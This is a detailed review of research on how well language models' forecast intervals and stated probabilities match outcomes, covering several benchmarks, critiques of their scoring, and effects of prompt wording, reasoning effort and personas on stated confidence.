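### Large numbers, hard questions and longer reasoning

Coverage falls as the quantities get larger. When the outcome was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes. Above 100,000, most contained less than 65%, and several less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. They are probably right, but they sorted the questions by outcome, which would produce some of this decline with any forecaster. The group with the largest outcomes includes a disproportionate number of surprisingly large ones, which intervals miss. Sorting by the model's own median would avoid this.

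The evidence that models give wider intervals when they know less has a similar problem. Qin and Andriushchenko divided each interval's width and error by the outcome, and found for every model that wider intervals went with larger errors. But dividing both by the same number can create a relationship by itself. Take an interval of 100 to 140, whose midpoint is 120. If the outcome is 120, the relative width is 0.33 and the relative error is 0. If the outcome is 12, the same interval has a relative width of 3.3 and a relative error of 9. A model that gave this interval every time would appear to give wider intervals when its errors were larger.

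The number of searches is a more useful signal. Across all models, coverage was about 86% on questions where the model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more on harder questions, not because searching makes the intervals worse. Either way, a reader who sees that a model searched many times has some reason to trust its interval less.

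Longer reasoning helped some models. In the setting with background but no search, coverage of 90% intervals was:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

The gain for Opus 4.5 is too large to be chance, and its interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74. The changes for GPT-5.1 could be chance. Even at the best setting, every model's coverage is more than ten points below 90%.

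Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three of the models for 80% and 95% intervals. The models gave wider intervals at higher levels, whereas people hardly change the width of theirs. But the models didn't widen them enough, and their coverage fell further short of the target at higher levels. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), a test on order-of-magnitude estimates, likewise found that coverage often levels off well below the target as the requested level rises. So asking for 99% intervals is not a dependable way to get intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time.

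### What naming a level does

Users often ask for a range without saying how likely it should be to contain the outcome. Qin and Andriushchenko compared prompts with and without a stated level of 90%, on the same questions and with search:

| Model | Coverage, no level named | Coverage, 90% named | Log interval score, no level named | Log interval score, 90% named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% | 11.4 | 7.3 |
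| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% | 10.7 | 7.0 |

Both models gave intervals whether or not the prompt named a confidence level, so this tests the effect of naming a level, not of asking for an interval. Naming a level adds two words to the prompt, and the gain of about seven points is more than three standard errors for each model.

The scores for prompts that named no confidence level are a little unfair, because Qin and Andriushchenko scored the answers as 90% intervals. Coverage of 67 or 68% is about what a range of one standard deviation either side of the estimate would give on a bell curve. When GPT-5.1 forecast the population of greater Montreal in 2027, it added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million without saying how plausible. If such unprompted ranges perform like the ones in this test, readers can expect about one in three to miss the outcome.

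The better interval score doesn't show that naming a confidence level makes the forecast itself more accurate, because wider intervals alone can improve the score of an overconfident model. On a bell curve, going from 68% to 75% coverage without moving the centre lowers the expected score from 5.3 to 4.8, or by 10%. The actual scores fell by about 35%. Either the models widened their intervals most on the questions they had got badly wrong, or naming a level led them to correct some gross errors, which would make their forecasts more accurate. Comparing the medians under the two prompts would show which happened. Qin and Andriushchenko's prompt collects a median with each interval, but they compare only the intervals. Until someone compares the medians, the finding supports only the claim that naming a level gives better information about uncertainty.

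### Questions with answers already in the news

A benchmark of forecasts should contain only questions that nobody could yet answer. Qin and Andriushchenko print three sample questions, and at least two of them could already be answered.

One question is how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171. The answer is 260. The models could search news up to the end of August, by which time the toll was unlikely to change much. Another question is how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. The answer, $300 billion, dates from the United Nations climate conference of November 2024.

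The silver question is also doubtful. It is about the deficit for all of 2025, but all questions resolved by January 2026, too early for a final count. The figure of 117.6 million ounces is therefore probably a trade body's estimate or projection. If the trade body published it before September, a model could have found it by searching.

The filter for uncertain outcomes let through some questions that were answerable in advance, though three examples can't show how common they are among the 1,000. Such questions raise coverage, because a model that finds the published number will put its interval around it. If a fifth of the questions were answerable in advance and GPT-5.4's intervals covered 98% of those, its coverage on the real forecasts would be 70% instead of 75%. Under the same assumptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's would be 74% instead of 79%.

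Other flaws would lower the reported coverage. If 5% of the recorded answers were wrong or in an unclear unit, even a perfectly calibrated model would score only about 86%. The choice of questions may also lower coverage, since surprising numbers are more likely to appear in news articles. Nobody has measured these effects, so the true coverage on real forecasts could be several points above or below the reported one. But it would take an implausible number of bad answers to explain a shortfall of 11 to 28 points, so the overconfidence is almost certainly real.

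These problems affect the test of naming a confidence level less, because both prompts used the same questions. If anything, questions with published answers make the measured effect smaller, since a model that has found the answer will give an interval that contains it with either prompt.

### Newer models on economics experiments

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports much better coverage, partly with newer models. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments and asked them to predict the results, such as how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the share of visitors who buy something. The models had no search tool, and Vivalt used only papers whose results became public after a model's training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

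The models gave 10% and 90% quantiles, which form an 80% interval. For five of the six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the intervals contained the outcome between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, rates that Vivalt could not statistically distinguish from 80%. GPT-5.1 was the exception, at 65.3%.

Two models took part in both tests, and their results don't show that newer models have solved the problem. GPT-5.1 was about 15 points short of its target on both tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was 16 points short on the news questions but at most 5 short on the economics questions. The difference between Claude's results must come from the task or the prompt, since the model was the same.

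Two features of Vivalt's test make good coverage easier. Most of the effects are small compared with the ordinary variation in the measured outcome, so an interval of modest width around zero would contain many of them. Before scoring, she also corrected forecasts given in the wrong unit if the mistake was clear from the question and the forecast alone. This removes the kind of error that may dominate the scores in QuantSightBench.

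The prompt may also have helped, because it told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the true effect and sampling noise in the study. Soll and his colleagues found that people allow too little for uncertainty about the true effect. Vivalt tried other prompts and found little change in accuracy, but she did not test whether this instruction was responsible for the coverage.

The small number of papers is also a limitation. GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions come from only 21 papers, and when one result in a paper surprises forecasters, the others tend to as well. In the worst case, where all the intervals for a paper hit or miss together, the standard error would be almost 9 points. Astra's true coverage could be several points below 80% without the test detecting it.

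Vivalt's evidence that an interval's width indicates the likely size of the error is stronger than QuantSightBench's. She sorted the forecasts into five groups by width and found that errors were generally larger in the groups with wider intervals. She did not divide widths or errors by the actual result, so a surprisingly small result could not inflate both. Part of the link between width and error may reflect small experiments, whose results are noisy and hard to predict. Even so, wider intervals on those forecasts help a reader decide which forecasts to rely on.

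### Machine-learning experiments

Some experiments have had less favourable results. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how a change to a machine-learning program, such as stronger regularization or more rounds of training, would affect the program's performance on 24 public datasets. The model's 80% intervals contained the outcome only 46 to 54% of the time, depending on what else was in the prompt. Its central forecasts were no more accurate than predicting no change. The model ran at low reasoning effort, which may have worsened its results.

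Ning and colleagues also tested whether forecasts improved when the prompt included a written explanation of why the change should work. On these datasets, the explanations made the intervals 21% wider, but the intervals contained the outcome 49.3% of the time with explanations and 51.4% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test of whether explanations help, because more than half of the explanation forms were blank.

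In a separate set of 120 simulated experiments, the explanations made the intervals for one measure of error more than nine times as wide on average, but coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%. Widening an interval improves coverage only if the original would have missed the outcome, and a few enormous intervals can raise the average width that much while the rest stay too narrow. Average width is therefore a poor guide to whether a request has made a model suitably cautious.

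### Quantities that already exist

Other tests ask about existing quantities instead of future ones. The model is unlikely to have read the answers, so it still has to put a range around an unknown number. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, computed 178 averages for randomly chosen groups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. The models gave a probability distribution for each average. Their estimates were roughly as good as those from a random sample of five people or companies.

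On a bell curve, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the estimate. For company funding, the best models tested needed three standard deviations to reach 80%. For pay in job listings, the models' intervals were too wide. Wider distributions tended to have larger errors in the health data, but not reliably in the other two datasets. Renda and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the way they asked for the distribution, but none of these made much difference. The models, which included GPT-4o and o4-mini, are now well behind the best available, but the results show that overconfidence on one subject may not carry over to another.

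Models' intervals still miss the true value too often when the models are given data to analyse. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated causal effects, and only 39% of their 95% intervals contained the true effect, out of more than 2,000 intervals. Formulas for intervals usually account only for random noise in the data, so a model that chooses the wrong method, for instance by leaving out a factor that influences both cause and effect, can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

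### Numerical questions in tournaments

The questions in the Metaculus tournaments are live, so no model can have seen the answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of the ten best bots beat ten professional forecasters by 3.5 points per question on numerical questions in early 2026. The bots had trailed by 23 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus warns against relying on the breakdown by question type because the samples are small. The 2026 result is based on fewer than 30 questions.

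The score compares how much probability each team placed near the outcome. Overconfidence lowers a team's score because a narrow distribution puts little probability on unexpected outcomes. But the score is relative, so if the professionals' distributions are also too narrow, the bots can win even if their intervals contain the outcome less often than they should. Metaculus does not report how often either team's intervals contained the outcome.

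Two features of the tournament also protect against bad intervals, and a person who asks one model for one interval has neither. First, Metaculus rejects any numerical forecast that puts almost no probability within the question's allowed range, so the worst answers, including many in the wrong units, never count. Second, the team forecast averages the bots' distributions. If one bot expects 100 to 120 and another 130 to 150, the average covers both ranges and is wider than either bot's forecast.

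*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several prize-winning bot makers thought the standard template handled numerical questions poorly. One got better results by asking the model for a mean and a standard deviation instead of a list of percentiles.

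## How well a stated probability follows accuracy

When a language model gives its answers 90% confidence, usually fewer than 90% of them are right. The gap was about nine percentage points in a broad test on questions with known answers, and between 4 and 16 points for five models on prediction-market questions. A scoring mistake probably produced the best-known figures for prediction-market questions, which show a much larger gap. The little direct evidence on the forecasting agents of 2026 suggests that the problem is smaller and varies between systems.

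### Questions with known answers

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Claude, on six sets of questions. The models either answered and stated the probability that they were right, or gave a probability for each option. The paper reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Pooling its detailed tables gives about 81% and 72%, so the reported levels look high for this mix of questions, but the gap is nine points either way.

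The gap differs a great deal between question sets. These are averages over the 11 models, computed from the same tables:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
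| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Unlike the others, HaluEval uses a prompt that tells the model it has already given a certain answer, which is wrong about half the time, and asks how likely that answer is to be right.

### The hard–easy effect

The models were too cautious on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, which is the hard–easy effect again. Noise alone can produce this effect, so it doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the models' judgment.

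Suppose half the questions in a test are hard and the model gets 50% of them right, while the other half are easy and it gets 90% right. The model correctly judges whether a question is hard or easy only 75% of the time. Of the questions it judges easy, it will get 80% right (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%), and of those it judges hard, 60%. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore state 80% confidence on the first group and 60% on the second. If a researcher then sorts the questions by their real difficulty, the model's average confidence will be 65% on the hard ones, which is 15 points too high, and 75% on the easy ones, which is 15 points too low.

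The model in this example could not have done better with what it knew, and its average confidence over the whole test equals its accuracy, 70%. The hard–easy pattern therefore doesn't prove miscalibration. But a user who asks only unusually hard questions will see overconfidence even from a model that is well calibrated on ordinary ones. Michael and colleagues accept that part of their nine-point gap arises this way, because their tests included some very hard questions.

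### LifeEval

In most tests, a model has to guess how hard a question is. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval so that the difficulty is visible in the question itself. It works like this:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model predicts the age at death, say 78.
3. The model states the chance that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For 5 years, that means a death between 73 and 83.
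4. The researchers compute the true chance from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For each age from 73 to 83, they multiply the chance that a man alive at 25 reaches that age by the chance that he then dies at it, and they add up the 11 products.

If the sum were 33% and the model had stated 35%, it would be overconfident by two percentage points on that item. Because the researchers compare the model's number with a probability rather than a single death, luck doesn't affect the result. Even the best possible guesses would be within the stated distance only 56.8% of the time on average.

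On the hardest items, where the prediction had to be within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance therefore rose by 82 percentage points between the two, while the models' confidence rose by only 46. Uncertainty about the difficulty is a poor explanation for this difference, because the prompt states the margin.

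### Reasoning models and chat models

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models. On LifeEval the two groups made almost equally good predictions, but they differed widely in what they said about them:

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
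| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The reasoning models had better calibration and much better discrimination. Claude Haiku 3 was at the other extreme. It averaged 80% confidence, and its overconfidence rose almost exactly as much as the difficulty did, so its confidence barely changed with the margin.

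Some of the reasoning models may simply have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of o3's, and almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. On answers with no such signs, the reasoning advantage was smaller but remained, with calibration errors of 0.037 and 0.071 for the two Claude models and 0.084 to 0.270 for the chat models.

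It is harder to say that reasoning caused the difference in calibration between the groups. LifeEval prompted every model to reason first, and the chat group includes older and much smaller models. On the two trivia sets, the groups' average calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.10 against 0.12 on BoolQ and 0.06 against 0.07 on SciQ. Individual reasoning models also did badly on some sets. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in HaluEval's answers was 96% when 52% were true, the worst calibration error of the 11 models on that set. On the SAT questions, o3 was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident.

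### KalshiBench

None of those questions calls for a forecast. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test of 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. All the questions closed in October and November 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the five models tested, and 40% of them resolved yes.

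The models could not search for news. The prompt consisted of the question, its resolution rules, the required format and an instruction to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5's training data ended in April, so it forecast autumn events from information about half a year old.

Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. Answering 40% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.24, and only Claude did better than that. GPT-5.2 scored 0.433. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

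The figures for GPT-5.2 are almost certainly wrong, and those for three other models probably are too. The models were supposed to answer yes or no, then give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, but it gave a probability below 50% only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead. If it replied "no" and "90", meaning a 90% chance of no, Nel scored this as a 90% chance of yes.

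This mistake would explain a conflict between two of Nel's tables. In one, GPT-5.2 was right 34% of the time when its confidence was above 90%. In the other, it was wrong 28% of the time at that level, so right 72% of the time. The 34% is the share of those questions that resolved yes. Answers from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to follow both readings of the request, while Claude's mostly follow the intended one.

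Nel also reports each model's average confidence in the answer it gave, which avoids the problem. The last column below estimates the Brier score for that confidence from the published averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer | Overconfidence (points) | Brier score, published | Brier score, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
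| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.347 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

All five models are still overconfident, and Claude is still the best calibrated. Three models score slightly better than the base rate's 0.24 and two slightly worse, but the standard error on 300 questions is around 0.015, so chance could explain any of these differences. The results therefore don't support the claim that only one model beats the base rate.

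Discrimination, meaning how much less often a model is wrong when it is more confident, was weak, and the models rank differently on it. When DeepSeek was more than 90% sure, it was wrong 15% of the time, against 36% overall, though this is based on a few dozen answers. Claude was wrong 21% of the time at that level, against 31% overall. Kimi's error rate fell only from 33% to 31%, and Qwen's from 34% to 32%, so a reader learned almost nothing from their high confidence.

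A larger test supports the milder reading. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked only for a probability, again without any search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, all four Claude models beat the base rate, scoring 0.183 to 0.192 against 0.216 (lower is better). Some of these models had training data running past June, which may have included a few outcomes, but the best score came from Claude Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March. Qwen2.5, a much older model, matched the base rate with 32 billion parameters and did worse with 7 billion. Without news, a strong model can beat the base rate on such questions, but not by a lot; Opus 4.1 improved on it by 15%.

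### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated, while Nel found the opposite. Correcting the scoring mistake, which had increased GPT-5.2's gap from 15 points to almost 40, removes much of the disagreement. Even after the correction, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, which both reasoned at length, were more overconfident than Claude.

Difficulty can't account for that, because all five models on KalshiBench answered the same questions, as did the two groups on LifeEval. Difficulty does help to explain why every model was overconfident on KalshiBench, where accuracy was only about two thirds.

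The sample is large enough to show that GPT-5.2 was overconfident. The standard error of its accuracy is 2.7 points, so chance does not explain its gap of 14.8 points, though it could explain Claude's gap of 4.5. Small samples also inflate the expected calibration error, because the accuracy within each group of answers varies by chance. On 300 questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that spread its probabilities the way Claude did would still have an error of about 0.06, so half of Claude's 0.120 may be noise. LifeEval avoids this noise by using true probabilities, so the reasoning models' 0.037 on LifeEval is not comparable with Claude's 0.120.

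The type of task probably matters more. A model can work out a LifeEval answer from what it knows about mortality, and extra thinking brings it closer to the right number. It can't calculate whether a bill will pass by November in the same way. The small difference between the groups on trivia fits this explanation, since thinking longer doesn't supply a missing fact.

Nel suggests that long reasoning on a forecast may only add arguments for the first guess. That is plausible, but KalshiBench can't test it, because it compares different companies' models and never the same model at two levels of effort. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in a standard and a higher-reasoning version, with the same prompt and with news supplied. The higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 8.6 points per question in the higher-reasoning version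 and 6.5 in the standard one. The score measures overall accuracy, not calibration, but it penalizes confident mistakes severely, so more reasoning can't have made these models drastically overconfident.

Access to news might also explain the difference, since the Metaculus bots had it and Nel's models did not, but the evidence is mixed. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models up to 30 news summaries for each of 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. Most were still overconfident, mainly about events they rated likely. Qwen3-32B gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened half the time. GPT-4.1 was almost perfectly calibrated up to about 70% but much less so above that. The reasoning models o3 and o3-pro were better calibrated than the others.

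*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested ten models with and without search on 150 Kalshi markets, at five points between each market's opening and closing, with the market price hidden. Search improved every model's overall Brier score. But even without search, GPT-5.2's Brier score just after the markets opened, when few people had traded, was 12.5% better than the market price's. A model as badly calibrated as Nel's published figures imply could hardly have done that. So a lack of news makes forecasts worse but does not explain those figures, and supplying news does not remove overconfidence.

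On current evidence, more reasoning improves both calibration and discrimination when the model can calculate the probability. It also improves accuracy on real forecasts, but nobody has cleanly measured its effect on calibration there.

### Forecasting agents in 2026

The models in these tests are no longer the best available, and most serious AI forecasts now come from agents that search repeatedly and combine several answers. Few calibration figures exist for these agents. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it gave only accuracy figures, and an agent could match superforecasters on accuracy while being quite overconfident. If every probability is ten percentage points off, the Brier score worsens by only 0.1² = 0.01, which an agent can offset by being slightly better at distinguishing events that will happen from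 those that won't.

The most direct evidence is favourable. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on prediction markets, reports the terms of the Brier score separately. The language-model agents in its reported results had low miscalibration. Their resolution, which reflects how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't, was close to the market's or better.

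Results from football are less uniform. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches. They made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. The sample is small for measuring calibration. If the matches are split into five groups by stated probability, each group has about 20, and its observed frequency has a standard error of around 10 percentage points. Still, two agents that pick the same winners can deserve different amounts of trust when they state a probability of 80%.

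Metaculus's spring tournament gives indirect evidence of how well bots' probabilities follow their accuracy. On 63 yes/no questions, the team of ten bots trailed the professionals by an average of 2.5 points per question. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the bots had said 99% and the professionals 90% for an event that then didn't happen, the bots would have lost 230 points. Averaged over all 63 questions, that is 3.7 points per question, more than the actual gap. The bot team therefore can't have made many more mistakes of that kind than the professionals did, unless it also beat them by very large margins on other questions.

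The team's forecast, however, was the median of ten bots, which removes any single bot's extreme answer. Many systems also adjust the probabilities before anyone sees them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an agent that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench and uses statistical calibration to counter the models' biases. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, such an adjustment improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions from two earlier tournaments, as much as correcting a 13-point error in every forecast. An agent's good calibration record therefore doesn't show how well calibrated the underlying model's answers are when someone asks it directly.

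People who work with these systems still see overconfidence. Telling the Future lists overconfidence in their own reasoning as a flaw that agents sometimes show, and Metaculus found that bot makers' advice often included ways to avoid overconfidence. In their August survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) also count it among the risks of such forecasts and warn that a long rationale is not evidence of good calibration.

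How much agents' discrimination helps a reader depends on what the reader already knows. Lee and colleagues found that, with search, seven of the ten models beat the market on questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the price gives little information about the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score on these questions was 30% better than the market's. On questions priced below 10% or above 90%, all ten models did much worse than the market. Overconfidence is one possible reason, but excessive caution is another. If the market price is 97% and the event happens, a model that forecast 85% gets a Brier score (lower is better) 25 times as high as the market's.

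## How the wording and order of the request change stated confidence

A model's stated confidence in an answer depends partly on how the user asks for it. On questions with known answers, models state much higher confidence in an answer that appears to be their own than in the same answer from a user. Most changes to the request raise or lower confidence in all answers together. Lowering it improves calibration if the model was overconfident, but doesn't help the reader identify which answers to doubt.

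### Four ways to get a figure

- A number in the reply. The prompt asks for a percentage and the model writes one.
- A verbal phrase. The model picks one from a list. The list in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) runs from "No chance" to "Almost certain" in ten steps, each with its own range of probabilities.
- The probability of the word "true". The prompt shows a question with an answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The researcher then reads off the probability that the model assigns to "true" as its next word.
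- Agreement among repeated answers. The model answers the question in several separate rollouts. If seven out of ten give the same answer, the confidence in it is 70%.

The probability of "true" comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In the same year Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to write probabilities that followed its accuracy (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). Tian and colleagues then found, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), that models trained as chat assistants are better calibrated in the numbers they write than in the probabilities they assign to words. But the written numbers were still too high. Xiong and colleagues' *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most were between 80 and 100%, usually multiples of five, as Jhang (2026) recounts in *Hearsay or Fact?*

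Later work has weakened the case for asking models to write their confidence as a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight chat models. The average expected calibration error was 0.29 for the probability of "true", 0.50 for verbal phrases and 0.61 for written percentages. The errors are this large partly because three quarters of the answers the models had to judge were wrong. The figure for phrases also depends on how researchers convert them to percentages. These researchers counted "high" as 83%, and counting it as 75% would make the same replies look less overconfident.

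For yes/no forecasts, *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecaster that averages all the percentages the model might have written, weighting each by the probability that the model would write it. If the model has a 60% chance of writing 70 and a 40% chance of writing 80, the forecast is 74%. The method also reports the standard deviation of these percentages, here about 5 points, but that measures only how much the model's possible answers vary.

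### Small changes of wording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded the request for confidence in seven ways, for example by changing the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%) or the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"). Stated confidence was less stable under these changes (stability score 0.913) than under changes to the prompt for the answer (0.986).

*Look It Up* (2025) reports more reassuring results for newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their confidence on 100 questions under two similar wordings, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But the correlation would be 1 even if one wording raised every rating by ten points, so it doesn't show whether the overall level of confidence changed.

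Asking for several estimates of one probability makes answers less extreme. Jhang asked 15 model set-ups for five weighted estimates instead of one, and in every set-up fewer answers fell at the ends of the scale. The questions had no true probabilities to compare with, so it is unclear whether the less extreme answers were better.

The wording of a request can also make it unclear what the stated confidence refers to, as apparently happened with GPT-5.2 on KalshiBench. Asking only for the probability that the event will happen avoids this confusion.

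### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and filled in one of the four options as the answer. One version put the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and asked about "your answer". The other put it in the user's message and asked about "the answer". The table shows how much higher confidence was in the first version.

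| Way of asking | Six open-weight models (average) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Written percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal phrase | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The effect varied widely between models, from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3 model when confidence was given as a written percentage. Flattery can't explain the effect, because it would make a model more confident in the user's answer.

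Each option was presented in turn as the model's "own" answer, so the models often had to rate answers they would never have chosen. In further tests with a single free-form answer, the average effect was usually smaller but still 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on the test and how the models were asked.

The study recommends presenting the model's answer as the user's, which improved the average Brier score for written percentages from 0.55 to 0.35. Most of that gain could come from lower confidence alone, so it doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence fell from about 79% to 61%, and only 25% of the answers were right. A model that gave every option the same confidence would improve its score from 0.48 to 0.32 by lowering that confidence from 79% to 61%.

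Seeing its own answer also makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then asked again, usually adding advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. So a user who wants a second estimate to average with the first should probably ask for it in a new conversation.

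### Before or after the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used a method called Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, in which the model estimates its confidence without giving answers in the same prompt. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, and a separate prompt asks for the answers. The fairest comparison is with a quiz prompt, in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level.

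| Expected calibration error (points) | Confidence stated with each answer | Quiz prompt | Answer-Free Confidence Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the paper's results by subject. Its column of averages seems to swap Claude and GPT-4o, so the 58% reduction in error it reports for GPT-4o belongs to Claude, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

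The gains were largest on hard questions. But on college biology, where Claude got about 90% right, its error rose from 7.9 points with the quiz prompt to 17.1, probably because its confidence was now too low. This pattern suggests a general drop in confidence.

There is also evidence that GPT-4o distinguishes easier from harder questions better when it estimates its accuracy without answering them. On two sets of 100 factual questions, it got 74% right on the easier set and 36% on the harder one. It estimated 78% for both sets when it answered first, but 75% and 25% when it estimated without answering. However, the method gives one figure for ten questions, so a reader can't tell which of the ten answers to doubt.

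In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked newer models about one question at a time and found that their stated confidence was usually a little better after the answer than before it. GPT-5.4's calibration error on logic questions fell from 0.38 to 0.29. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.19 to 0.11, and its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.79. On factual questions, the calibration error of both models hardly changed. On logic questions, Claude's area under the ROC curve got worse, falling from 0.77 to 0.70.

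*CALIBER* (2026) explains one reason to expect confidence stated after answering to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Before answering, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, but afterwards it can estimate the chance that its particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts. The correct confidence beforehand is 70% every time. Afterwards, a model that could spot its own mistakes would give nearly 100% to the seven right answers and nearly 0% to the three wrong ones.

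Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of models in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* and found that a model evaluates its answer while writing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. A model asked for its confidence before answering has no such evaluation to retrieve.

The conflict between Xu's results and Kale's may also come from the format (one count for ten questions, or a percentage for each) or from the models, since those Xu tested date from 2024. Kale's prompts also differ in content as well as order, because only the prompt given before the answer includes an instruction to think about possible failure modes.

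### Personas

Xu and colleagues also gave the models roles to play. All three models were more confident as an "expert" and less confident as a "layman", while their accuracy stayed about the same. Roles defined by race, gender or age made Llama and Claude underconfident, again with little effect on accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence changed much less.

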